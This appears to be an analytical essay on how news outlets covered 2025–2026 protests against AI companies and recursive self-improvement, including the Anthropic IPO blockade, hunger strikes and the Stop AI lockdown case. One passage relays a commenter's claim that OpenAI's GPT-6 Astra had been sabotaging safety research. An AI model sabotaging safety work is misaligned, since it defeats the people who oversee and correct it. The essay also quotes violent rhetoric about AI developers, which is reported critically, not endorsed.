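Mission Local and KQED both put the arrests of 19 November 2026 in their headlines, but their articles then emphasized different things. Pho's second and third paragraphs describe the scene at the door, including the handcuffs, a protester whom police dragged away while the crowd chanted, and the officers who then guarded the entrance. The first person he cites is a police lieutenant, who said the four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free. The demand for a ban on RSI comes in the fifth paragraph, just after a remark about the week's heavy rain. This coverage is close to the protest paradigm, except that Pho quotes Anthropic's own warning about catastrophic risk in the fourth paragraph. Readers therefore learn that the technology might be dangerous before they learn what the protesters want done about it.

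KQED's report has one sentence on the arrests before its second paragraph lists the protesters' fears, which included an AI bubble as well as loss of control. The fourth paragraph explains recursive self-improvement (RSI) and quotes Anthropic's view that it could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The opening features the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and, in a photograph, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, but cites no police officers.

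KQED's article described the protest's main demand slightly differently from a participant's post on the forum LessWrong. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) described the main request as a government ban on RSI, a voluntary halt by the companies, or both. KQED wrote that "some" protesters wanted Anthropic and other companies to ban it. That sentence presented the main demand as one of several and left out the government ban. KQED may have described a mixed crowd accurately, and Raemon was only one participant, but a reader of that paragraph could easily miss that anybody wanted the government to act.

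The other two reports are harder to interpret. Katsuyama left the arrests out of her headline and summary for the television station KTVU, but judging by its file name, the attached picture shows them. Someone who saw the link on social media may have seen a sober headline beside a picture of a person in handcuffs.

Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) is unsigned and appears to draw heavily on KQED's report, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence. Still, it shows that an article with a headline about arrests can include much of the argument. It quotes Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was blocking the entrance, calling the office "a crime scene" and saying the companies' chief executives admit that their race threatens human extinction. It also quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, on why governments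 should step in. A study that coded only headlines would classify this article as coverage of disorder and miss both arguments.

### Protests about other harms

Earlier the same day, New York police arrested four people at the entrance to the Nasdaq building in Times Square. KQED's subheading describes the protests in both cities as "over AI risk". That is misleading if readers take "AI risk" to mean a catastrophe, because the New York protesters mostly talked about other things.

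In *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, published on the technology website Futurism, Wilkins (2026) reported the organisers' argument that insiders could sell their shares while index funds left ordinary people's retirement savings exposed to any losses. He then discussed surveillance and the American military's use of Claude in its war with Iran. One of the arrested protesters wanted to "freeze reckless AI development" and complained about water for data centres. The article mentions neither extinction nor RSI.

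*Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (Pak, 2026) describes speeches about the environment, the war and health care. The headline of *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* (Common Dreams, 2026) is about the power of wealthy technology companies, and the summary is about workers' bargaining power and who will share the wealth AI creates.

These writers were sympathetic to the protesters but still led with the arrests. Pak wrote that four people "staged a sit-in". Wilkins, describing the same act, wrote that they "rushed to block" the door and that police carted them off. His version sounds more disorderly, but nearly all the rest of his article is about the protesters' grievances, so a researcher who judged his attitude by his verbs would get it wrong.

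The August occupation of a building that houses OpenAI's Washington office is an even better example. The headline of Wilkins (2026) is *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. But in the article, more than 30 students "came together" to occupy the lobby, and the police "stormed" it two hours later and arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The label above the headline is a joke, "JailGPT", but the line below it gives a protester's explanation that her friends had chosen to risk arrest.

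That protester, Raya Gupta, spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and technology companies buying elections. The banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and some protesters held signs saying that OpenAI had bought their senator. The organisers were the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which opposes AI. Wilkins concluded that AI has become an "omni-cause" for Americans of all political persuasions.

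In both cities, a reporter who left out extinction was describing the protest fairly. Coverage can omit loss of control because the journalist dropped it or because nobody at the protest raised it, and only the first is a fault in the reporting. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to code the speeches, signs and press releases as well as the news, as Gardham did for climate groups. Campaigners against RSI face a related problem, because a reader who followed all these events could reasonably conclude that AI protesters are against billionaires.

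### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and the campaigner Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's London offices. According to Futurism, Reichstadter's fast lasted 30 days. Some later articles mention the fasts briefly as background. Goldman mentions Reichstadter's alongside the time he climbed a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, Wilkins's report on an alleged threat to kill or injure people, lists hunger strikes among Stop AI's past activities. Neither passage explains what the strikers were asking for, but such brief mentions don't show how reporters covered the fasts at the time.

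The coverage of Elliot Callender's strike, which began on 23 November 2026, was more informative. In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), from the website Tom's Hardware, the headline gives recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the reason for the strike, then adds that Callender "threatens" to fast for more than 40 days and to target OpenAI next. The summary quotes him as saying that this would be bad press for Anthropic. Readers learn the subject of the protest straight away, but the details that follow are about pressure on a company and don't explain why RSI might be dangerous.

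TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) states the danger more plainly, because its headline quotes the warning that Callender wanted, "AI might kill everyone". Its summary reports that he would end the strike if any one of his eight conditions were met.

The Gizmodo article *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reported other conditions from Callender's list. Callender wanted Anthropic to stop RSI, stop training and developing AI, and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. A long list allows each reporter to pick a different item. The warning is easy to picture and Anthropic could issue it immediately, but the demand for 80% of its cash and revenue might make Callender look unrealistic.

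Davis writes in a slightly amused tone. He introduces "someone going by the name Elliot Callender", and the line beneath the headline mentions a "Thanksgiving non-meal" with supporters. The picture shows Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rather than the striker. None of this is hostile, and the headline states the cause more clearly than KQED's or Mission Local's did on IPO day. But Davis defines RSI as the "theoretical point" at which AI begins to improve itself, which makes it sound remote. A reader new to RSI might wonder why anyone would stop eating over it. Pho's definition in November was more useful to campaigners because it included the result they feared.

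Pho's December article quotes Callender first, on the risk of dying. A photograph shows a young man in an orange jacket at the strike with a sign telling Anthropic to stop doing "really stupid idea". The initials spell RSI, which stands for recursive self-improvement, but readers who don't know the term will see only that he is calling something stupid.

### Arrests in some headlines, the danger in others

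The table counts the headlines about disruptive protests from August to early December 2026. It includes one event not yet mentioned, the jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn, who had locked the doors of OpenAI's offices during a protest.

| Event | Headlines | Mention arrests or jail | Name RSI or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation in Washington, August | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn, August | 1 | 1 | 0 |
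| San Francisco blockade, 19 November | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| New York sit-in, 19 November | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Callender's hunger strike | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The most likely reason for the contrast is that the hunger strike had produced no arrests to report. The headline "Four arrested outside Anthropic" makes sense without the protesters' motive, but "man refuses food outside Anthropic" makes readers wonder why, so the writer has to explain. If that is right, the protesters' choice of tactic affects which attributes reach the headline, even when the cause is the same.

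The difference may instead come from the type of outlet. The three headlines that named RSI or extinction came from technology websites, whose readers may already know what self-improving AI is, while all four headlines about the San Francisco blockade came from local news outlets. Mission Local was the only outlet in this small group to cover both the blockade and the hunger strike, and neither of its headlines named the danger. The blockade headline was about arrests, and the hunger strike headline was about "drastic measures". That fits this explanation better, but it is a single outlet. A proper test would need several outlets that had each covered a blockade and a hunger strike.

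Kaufmyn's case shows that news of a punishment can still include the protester's own words. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) opens its headline with her appeal to technology leaders, calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, and says she is "sounding the alarm" about the chief executives of AI companies. The tone is respectful towards her, but someone who read only the headline would learn that she was alarmed without learning what danger she saw.

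None of these 13 headlines mocks the protesters as prophets of doom. The closest example is the word "doomer", which appears in two headlines from the other group of articles, about the alleged threat in 2025 and an attack in 2026. In this sample, ridicule of the belief accompanied reports of violence, not civil disobedience.

### Lawful marches

Lawful protest doesn't reliably produce a clearer message. In February 2026, hundreds of people marched through the area of London where several AI companies have offices. They wanted the heads of AI companies to commit publicly to pausing the training of the most advanced systems until governments had adequate rules. The headline *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest* mentions the size of the crowd and the place, and the word "organized" makes the event sound orderly, but it leaves out the demand for a pause.

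The article lists the marchers' concerns as a flood of AI-generated content, copyright, lost jobs, abusive images and catastrophic risk, in that order. One sign read "EXTINCTION=BAD", another called Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, "Demis the Menace", and the crowd chanted "Stop the slop". The article gave no space to arrests, but its coverage of the other complaints left less room for catastrophic risk.

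A San Francisco march in March 2026 had one organiser and one main demand, and the reports of it were more focused. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) states in its headline that protesters wanted a halt to advanced AI systems, and adds in its summary that such systems could improve themselves and pose existential risks. Futurism quoted Trazzi, an organiser, as saying that AI able to automate AI research could lead to human extinction. This is about as close as any of the 24 articles comes to the coverage that campaigners against RSI hope for.

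Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, covered a July march past the three companies' offices for Mission Local, mainly in photographs. The article's opening sentence describes a race to build the most powerful AI systems, but the captions are mostly about where people stood and what their banners said. One protester held a sign asking not to be killed. The coverage was friendly but had very little substance, like the coverage of the immigrants' marches in 2006.

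These marches suggest that making a single clear demand may matter as much as obeying the law. But the three marches also differed in size, city and organiser, so they can't show how much each factor mattered.

### The companies as witnesses

In several of these articles, the statements of the protest's target support the protesters, whereas in most of the protests in earlier research, reporters usually quoted the target against them. Pho quotes Anthropic's share documents, KQED quotes the company's website on how soon RSI might arrive, and in Futurism's report Trazzi points out that the heads of the laboratories say the risk is real.

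This lets reporters include the danger without vouching for an activist's opinion. It may also change what the story is about. Pho's opening sentence sets Anthropic's talk of the end of the world beside the paper millionaires that its share sale created. Readers could take the article to be about a real danger or about a hypocritical company that exploits talk of danger to raise money. Someone coding the article would have to record both the risk and the company's conduct, and could not tell from the text which one a reader would remember.

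### Evidence about readers

All of this evidence is about journalists' choices, and no survey has asked readers of these articles what they remember. A headline about arrests makes it plausible that people will think of arrests but doesn't show that they do, since some will have read past the headline and others will have seen a video instead.

Comments beneath articles show how some readers react, though people who comment aren't typical readers. One reader of an article about Stop AI on the technology blog Techdirt agreed that AI needed firm limits, but not for the group's reasons. This reader dismissed the idea of killer robots and expected AI to do harm through pollution, wasted resources and misinformation. Another thought that stopping AI altogether had been an overreaction even before the allegations of violence. Neither reader had simply adopted the article's main theme, that fear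 of extinction radicalises people.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

That article described how OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on Friday 21 November 2025. According to a message from an OpenAI employee that Wired obtained and Wilkins quoted, the company had information that a Stop AI activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to its staff. A senior member of OpenAI's security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

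The next day Stop AI named its co-founder Sam Kirchner in a statement, which Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes at length. The group alleged that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The member feared that he might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees. Stop AI said that it had expelled him, told the police and warned the companies, and that it knew of no specific threat. It described itself as "deeply committed to nonviolence" and said it wished no harm on anyone, including AI developers.

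Members had found Kirchner's home unlocked and empty that Friday morning. He missed a court hearing over an earlier protest, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing, and in July an Israeli news website wrote about the mysterious disappearance of a leading activist. These reports contain no evidence that he attacked anyone at OpenAI.

The articles differ on what Kirchner allegedly did. City Journal, an American magazine, reported that police had answered an emergency call about a man making threats near an OpenAI office, and that it was unclear whether the man was Kirchner. Goldman later reported, based on what callers told police, that Kirchner had threatened to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Goldman may have had better information by then.

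City Journal was less cautious about the alleged assault. It reported that, according to Stop AI, the other member had refused to let Kirchner buy a weapon with the group's money. In the statement that Techdirt quotes, the member refused Kirchner access to funds and later feared he might obtain a weapon. Stop AI may have given more detail elsewhere. If it didn't, City Journal turned the member's fear that Kirchner might get a weapon into a claim that he had tried to buy one.

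### From a missing man to a dangerous idea

Before the lockdown, these accounts associated Stop AI with blocked doors, arrests, a hunger strike and a stunt in which its public defender's office served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage. Coverage of the lockdown added an alleged assault, a possible weapon and a disappearance, and gave extinction a different role.

Wilkins's opening is an early example. He writes that, after so much "doomsaying" about AI, it was perhaps only a matter of time before heated rhetoric spilled into the real world. His headline states the violent threat as fact, although he writes "allegedly" in the text and includes Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence. He mentions existential risk in his first sentence to explain somebody's behaviour, but gives readers no reason to believe or doubt that the risk is real.

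In her Techdirt opinion piece, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of both groups, goes much further and compares the movement to doomsday cults. She argues that the belief in imminent extinction makes almost any action seem justified. She reproduces a 2024 post in which one of the activists, Reichstadter, wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many would get a bullet in the head. Reporters therefore had some reason to ask about violence, despite Stop AI's stated principles.

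Other critics made a similar argument in less insulting language. In a later article, Futurism quoted the philosopher Émile Torres, who said that people can commit to nonviolence but that the apocalyptic mindset still inclines them to think any measure might be justifiable. Futurism also observed that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI can sound like doomers too, which means the companies have helped to spread the mindset Torres criticized.

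A simple word count would misrepresent all these articles. "Extinction" and "existential risk" come up repeatedly, so a computer would record plenty of attention to the technical danger, but the writers actually discuss how the belief affects people who hold it. Such coverage could lead readers to associate AI risk itself with the protesters' image. Researchers would have to code whether an article treats extinction as a claim about AI or as a symptom of the speaker's state of mind.

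The April 2026 attack on Altman's home strengthened the association. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), an Associated Press story that Fortune published, calls the 20-year-old suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline. The label ties the alleged crime to a belief that many law-abiding people share. Goldman's headline two days later tied the attack to PauseAI and Stop AI, naming them as groups "facing questions".

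Goldman's article was fairer than that suggests. She reported Stop AI's account that the suspect had joined its online forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. She also quoted Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who studies anti-technology extremism, who warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology violently. Someone who read that far would understand the movement better than someone who saw only the headline.

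In July the Israeli website ynet published Kahan's *Leader of the Anti-AI Resistance Vanishes and Activists Prepare for War* (2026, in Hebrew). According to its summary, scientists' warnings of a technological apocalypse have influenced the groups, American security agencies are worried about them, and the disappearance has raised fears of a violent campaign. By then the story was about a whole movement rather than one missing man, and it was reaching readers far from San Francisco who had probably never seen a Stop AI protest.

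But the change didn't last in all the coverage. Four months later, the openings of the KQED and Mission Local reports on IPO day mention neither Kirchner nor the attack on Altman's home. Mission Local calls Reichstadter a co-founder of Stop AI without mentioning the group's statement that it had removed him.

The summary of Pho's December article makes the opposite criticism, that AI safety advocates' willingness to take drastic measures doesn't match their urgency, even though their movement is about the apocalypse. Weiss-Blatt thought the belief was dangerous because it might make people do anything, while Pho asks why most of the people who hold it do so little. Both judge the idea partly by how its believers behave, so a reader could finish either article with a strong opinion of the activists but no better idea of whether RSI is dangerous.

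## Can campaigners influence which aspect gets through?

Campaigners have some influence over which aspect gets through. They decide what to demand, who speaks, where to protest and what the signs say, and reporters have picked up some of these choices. There is much less evidence about what readers remember as a result, and campaigners disagree about nearly all of these choices.

### Sacrifice as a sign of seriousness

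Stop AI and the hunger strikers think people take a warning more seriously when the person giving it has something to lose. Wynd Kaufmyn, the retired teacher who went to jail over a blockade at OpenAI, said she wanted to "sound the alarm" (Holdo, *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, 2026). When Reichstadter ended his 2025 fast, he wrote that people "who have everything at stake" could not stand by (UnHerd, *Inside the AI resistance*, 2026).

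A related argument is that mild protest makes the warning sound insincere. If someone says a company may kill everybody and then only asks for a debate, listeners may conclude that the speaker doesn't believe it. A commenter in the online discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* reported seeing this happen. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* presents direct action as the step campaigners take after milder warnings have met with indifference.

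Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind, cared more about pressuring companies than about explaining the danger. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that a one-day protest doesn't pressure a company, but coming every day and "actually being annoying" does. He also thought the public already supported regulation and mainly needed to hear that it had a voice. If he is right, news coverage that leaves out the technical danger does less harm than other campaigners fear.

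The best reply is that sacrifice shows only that a protester is sincere. People have gone to jail for mistaken causes too, so a reader who knows nothing about RSI can't tell from the sacrifice whether the protester is right. A trial also gives the other side something to say. According to Holdo, the district attorney called the verdict against Kaufmyn a message that protesters can't endanger public safety. The MIT professor Max Tegmark called the trial farcical because Kaufmyn was going to jail while chief executives who say their products may cause extinction were not. Tegmark mentioned the danger, but a report that quotes both is mainly about whether Kaufmyn deserved jail.

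A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* objected that a fast would attract attention almost entirely from people who already agreed, and might encourage others to copy it. The first objection looks too strong, since UnHerd lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered the 2025 fasts. The second is harder to dismiss, because a 22-year-old was fasting outside Anthropic fourteen months later, though he may not have been copying anyone.

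### A moral message, never a threat

PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads, tries to control what people see at its protests. Its aim is "to deliver a moral message, never a threat". It described its rules in a public statement after the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025. Volunteers must obey the law, and one is assigned to keep the pavement clear. Organisers vet signs and reject some, such as those showing blood, and they forbid figurative language that someone could take as a threat.

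PauseAI's international guide to organising a protest focuses more on publicity. It recommends thick markers, large letters, few words and the group's orange colour, and it advises against swear words because the media often won't publish them. This advice is sensible, but it only removes reasons for an editor to reject a photograph.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a 2026 account of its strategy, PauseAI treats protests as a way to show politicians how large and serious its support is. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that leaders respond to worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. It also lists ways the movement could fail, including "Luddite-coding", in which people come to see PauseAI as against technology in general. The group watches for news coverage that describes it that way, in effect monitoring the attributes the media give it.

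A small, tidy protest may get no coverage, and vetting signs does not control most of what people learn about a group. In 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US, a separate organisation, over what it considered attacks on people's character. Elmore held that working for the AI companies is wrong and that there is no right way to tell people so. Some commenters in the discussion of the split thought her bluntness made it easier for others to speak up. Another had hesitated to join PauseAI's British branch because they believed the whole movement endorsed her approach.

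A commenter on PauseAI's strategy doubted that disclaimers would solve this problem, arguing that whatever one organisation does will reflect on the other unless one of them changes its name. That is plausible, because newspaper readers have little reason to remember which of two similarly named groups did what.

### Keeping activists at a distance

Some AI safety writers would prefer no popular movement at all. According to Transformer, the researcher Anton Leicht argued that one would expose reasonable organisations "to association with perceived crackpot protesters", and expected it to push for misguided policies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, feared that passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He cited the water use of data centres as one topic on which the two sides can't agree.

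Other critics think even lawful protest has the wrong associations. They say PauseAI's slogans and pickets remind people of activists who damage art and block roads, although PauseAI does neither. A British member answered that the group borrows Extinction Rebellion's look on purpose, so that people immediately see what is going on and the pictures are better. Both could be right, because a familiar style helps people recognise a protest and also reminds them of their opinion of earlier protesters.

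Working quietly with officials and companies has had some success. Advocates of AI safety influenced the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, the European Union's AI Act and Britain's AI Security Institute. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. PauseAI concludes that a politician who privately agrees will back down under lobbying unless voters are watching. One of its Australian volunteers recalled a political staffer who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. One conversation is weak evidence, but it illustrates how politicians can be unaware of a widespread worry.

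Keeping a distance from protesters may not work for AI safety organisations either. Nirit Weiss-Blatt blamed the alleged violence on the belief in extinction itself, which also affects researchers who have never protested. An organisation can't stop critics from mentioning it alongside groups it has chosen not to work with.

### Paying for the explanation

The policy and campaign organisation ControlAI and others instead pay online creators or supply them with material. A ten-minute video has room to explain how AI systems might build their successors, without a police response distracting from the explanation. This avoids the step in agenda-setting where a reporter chooses which attributes to emphasise.

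PauseAI's strategy contains a good reply, based on the sociologist Damon Centola's work. Broad exposure alone rarely leads people to take a risky or controversial public position. They usually need repeated contact with several people they trust. PauseAI also cites research on Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign of 1964. All the applicants already believed in the campaign, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising.

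However, this evidence is about recruiting activists. Campaigners who only want people to associate AI with loss of control need much less from each viewer, and PauseAI accepts that low-commitment actions can spread through broad exposure. For them, a greater danger is that the payment will draw attention away from the message. A commenter on PauseAI's strategy was already asking whether foreign money was behind opposition to the American AI industry. The TikTok study of Black Lives Matter also gives reason for caution, because videos in its debate category got fewer views than the others.

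### One demand or many

The campaign group Ban RSI organised its rally for the day of Anthropic's share sale around a single technical demand. The rally page, *Their IPO. Our lives*, defines RSI in nine words, as "AI doing the work of building more powerful AI", and uses another 62 to explain why it is dangerous. According to the page, progress will keep accelerating until a single year brings a century's worth, so that nobody has time to deal with the risks or can tell whether the systems are safe.

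Gardham found that coverage of climate protest gave 3% of its space to the protesters' message. At that share, a 600-word news story about an AI protest would have 18 words for the message. That is enough to say that the protesters oppose AI that builds better AI, but not to explain the danger. Without the explanation, such AI may sound like good news to readers.

The demand is also more complicated than its slogan. AI already helps to build AI, so Ban RSI would allow today's level of help but bar any stronger AI from working on its successor. It also says that a full, coordinated pause would be better, and that a ban on RSI would keep progress from accelerating but would not slow it down. Few short reports will include any of this. The crowd in Pho's report chanted "Stop AI!", which is easier to quote but is a different demand.

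Some of the evidence that a single demand produces clearer coverage comes from AI protests. Reports of the San Francisco march, which made one demand, were more focused than a report of the London march, though the marches also differed in other ways. But Just Stop Oil also had one demand, and few people in the survey could state it.

Waging Nonviolence (2025) argues the opposite, calling for a movement that connects Hollywood writers' strikes with walkouts by technology workers. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US described a compromise between the two approaches, telling Transformer that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI if they support its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks something similar has held the climate movement together, because its members all want less warming even though they disagree about a great deal else. She wasn't sure that people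 worried about copyright, jobs, privacy and extinction could agree on a shared goal.

A coalition brings more people to a protest, and large protests attract reporters. But if the same 18 words have to cover jobs, art, energy and extinction, each gets four or five. A larger protest may get more stories, but ten stories with five words each about extinction still wouldn't explain it. Brief mentions work well for jobs and art because they need little explanation, while extinction is the concern most likely to lose out.

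Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that this need not matter, because worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance can lead people to care about catastrophic risk. It cites a poll in which American voters felt worse about AI than about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The poll is evidence that many people are unhappy about AI and could be recruited, but not that they will move on from jobs to extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The branch keeps extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists, and returns to it when someone raises data centres. If the estimate is typical, other worries do bring some people into the movement, but many of them don't go on to make extinction their main concern.

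Broad support can also serve someone else's purpose. In the same discussion, a commenter relayed the fear that AI companies could set up a sham safety consortium, use public anger to restrict their rivals, and win an exemption for their own research. PauseAI replied that a precise demand is easier to defend, and that its central organisation can stop a branch from using the name if it drifts from PauseAI's policy. These safeguards may protect the policy, but they can't stop reporters from interviewing marchers who came because of copyright.

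### Who speaks, and at whose door

Katsuyama and KQED both featured researchers prominently in their reports of the protest on the day of the share sale, so reporters do notice credentials. This evidence comes from AI protest, but from only one event, and it concerns coverage rather than what readers remember. The argument for expert speakers is that they help readers remember the danger by giving them a reason to take it seriously and by drawing the reporter's questions towards the technology. A retired teacher who goes to jail is probably more sympathetic, but reporters will ask her about jail rather than the technology.

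Experts still have to persuade people. A commenter on Raemon's post about the rally wondered what could convince an outsider, without direct evidence, that Anthropic's models were misaligned, that is, pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. The commenter pointed out that the model that had been sabotaging safety research was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A professor outside Anthropic therefore had to warn about something that might happen there, even though the better example was at another company.

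Ban RSI said it targeted Anthropic because the company had invested the most in RSI and pushed other companies to do the same. It also wanted to keep discussion of the share sale from being all about profit. The sale was certain to attract reporters, but they had come for a story about money, and Ban RSI itself said that the dangers had nothing to do with how a company raises funds. The best evidence on targets comes from climate protest. Scheuch and colleagues found that actions aimed at industry drew more coverage, but Nylund and colleagues found that targeting a fossil fuel company rather than a shop made no difference to readers' opinions. A fitting target may therefore bring more coverage without making readers more sympathetic.

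### Page 32

Anthropic's prospectus gave the campaigners some of their best material. Page 32 mentions concerns, including some within the company, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and adds that the risks will grow as AI takes over AI research. Ban RSI printed the passage and asked people to bring signs that read "PAGE 32". It also quoted page 7, where the company clearly describes the process to investors in 11 words: "Each version of a Claude model assists in building the next".

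Pho quoted the warning, so this attribute reached at least one report. He may have found it without the protesters' help, because the prospectus was public and the line is hard to ignore. The sign is riskier than the quotation because a photograph of "PAGE 32" means nothing until someone explains it, although it may prompt a reporter to ask what it means.

Ban RSI's questions and answers also give reporters an explanation they could use. The case for preparing one comes partly from climate protest, where Gardham found that even the groups' own press releases contained very little science. But reporters can get their explanation elsewhere. KQED linked the term to Anthropic's page on the subject and described RSI as the idea that AI could "autonomously" build its successor. Ban RSI's definition doesn't require the AI to be autonomous, and it draws the line at today's level. KQED's readers might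 think the protesters wanted to ban something that hadn't started, when they were objecting to the next step in something the company was already doing.

### What happened with genetically modified food

European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops are an encouraging precedent for small groups. In the mid-1980s, most Europeans barely knew what the technology was. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients, several governments imposed bans, and in 1999 the European Union in effect stopped approving new crops for about three years.

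Some protesters dressed as superheroes and occupied the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. They got a lot of coverage, and opposition still grew. Odd protesters therefore don't always ruin a cause, but we can't tell from these figures whether the costumes helped, or whether opposition would have grown faster without them.

AI campaigners could conclude from this that they should blame somebody. Opponents of GM crops talked about "Monsatan" and "Frankenfoods", which are more memorable than a 10% chance of extinction. The sociologist William Gamson thought that abstract arguments about indirect future effects don't move even people who find them convincing. Ban RSI partly takes this approach, since its page accuses Anthropic of getting rich by gambling with people's lives. But people who absorb the accusation will have learned about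 the company's conduct, and perhaps nothing about RSI.

The word "Frankenfood" spread the idea that GM food was unnatural, while scientists broadly agree that it is safe to eat. Although the campaign is good evidence that protesters can help to change what people associate with a technology, it is poor evidence that they can teach the public an accurate technical argument, which is what campaigners against RSI say they want to do.

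Events that campaigners can't arrange also helped. The crisis over mad cow disease broke in March 1996, the month that GM crops arrived in Europe, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep the following February. The mad cow crisis made people distrust official assurances about food, and Dolly made genetic technology seem eerie, though neither had anything to do with the safety of GM crops. Protest increased during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in opinion the protesters caused.

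Some of the campaign's success didn't depend on public opinion at all. Activists destroyed experimental crops, often secretly, to make trials more expensive, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The campaign also had Green parties in government and a coalition that included farmers, consumer groups and religious groups. Shoppers gave up very little when a supermarket changed its ingredients, whereas many people would miss their chatbot. (A ban on RSI would let them keep it, if a reporter found room to mention that.)

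Some of the people protesting against AI have built it, which gives AI campaigners an advantage that opponents of GM food lacked. Greenpeace and farmers led the movement against GM food, not biotechnologists.
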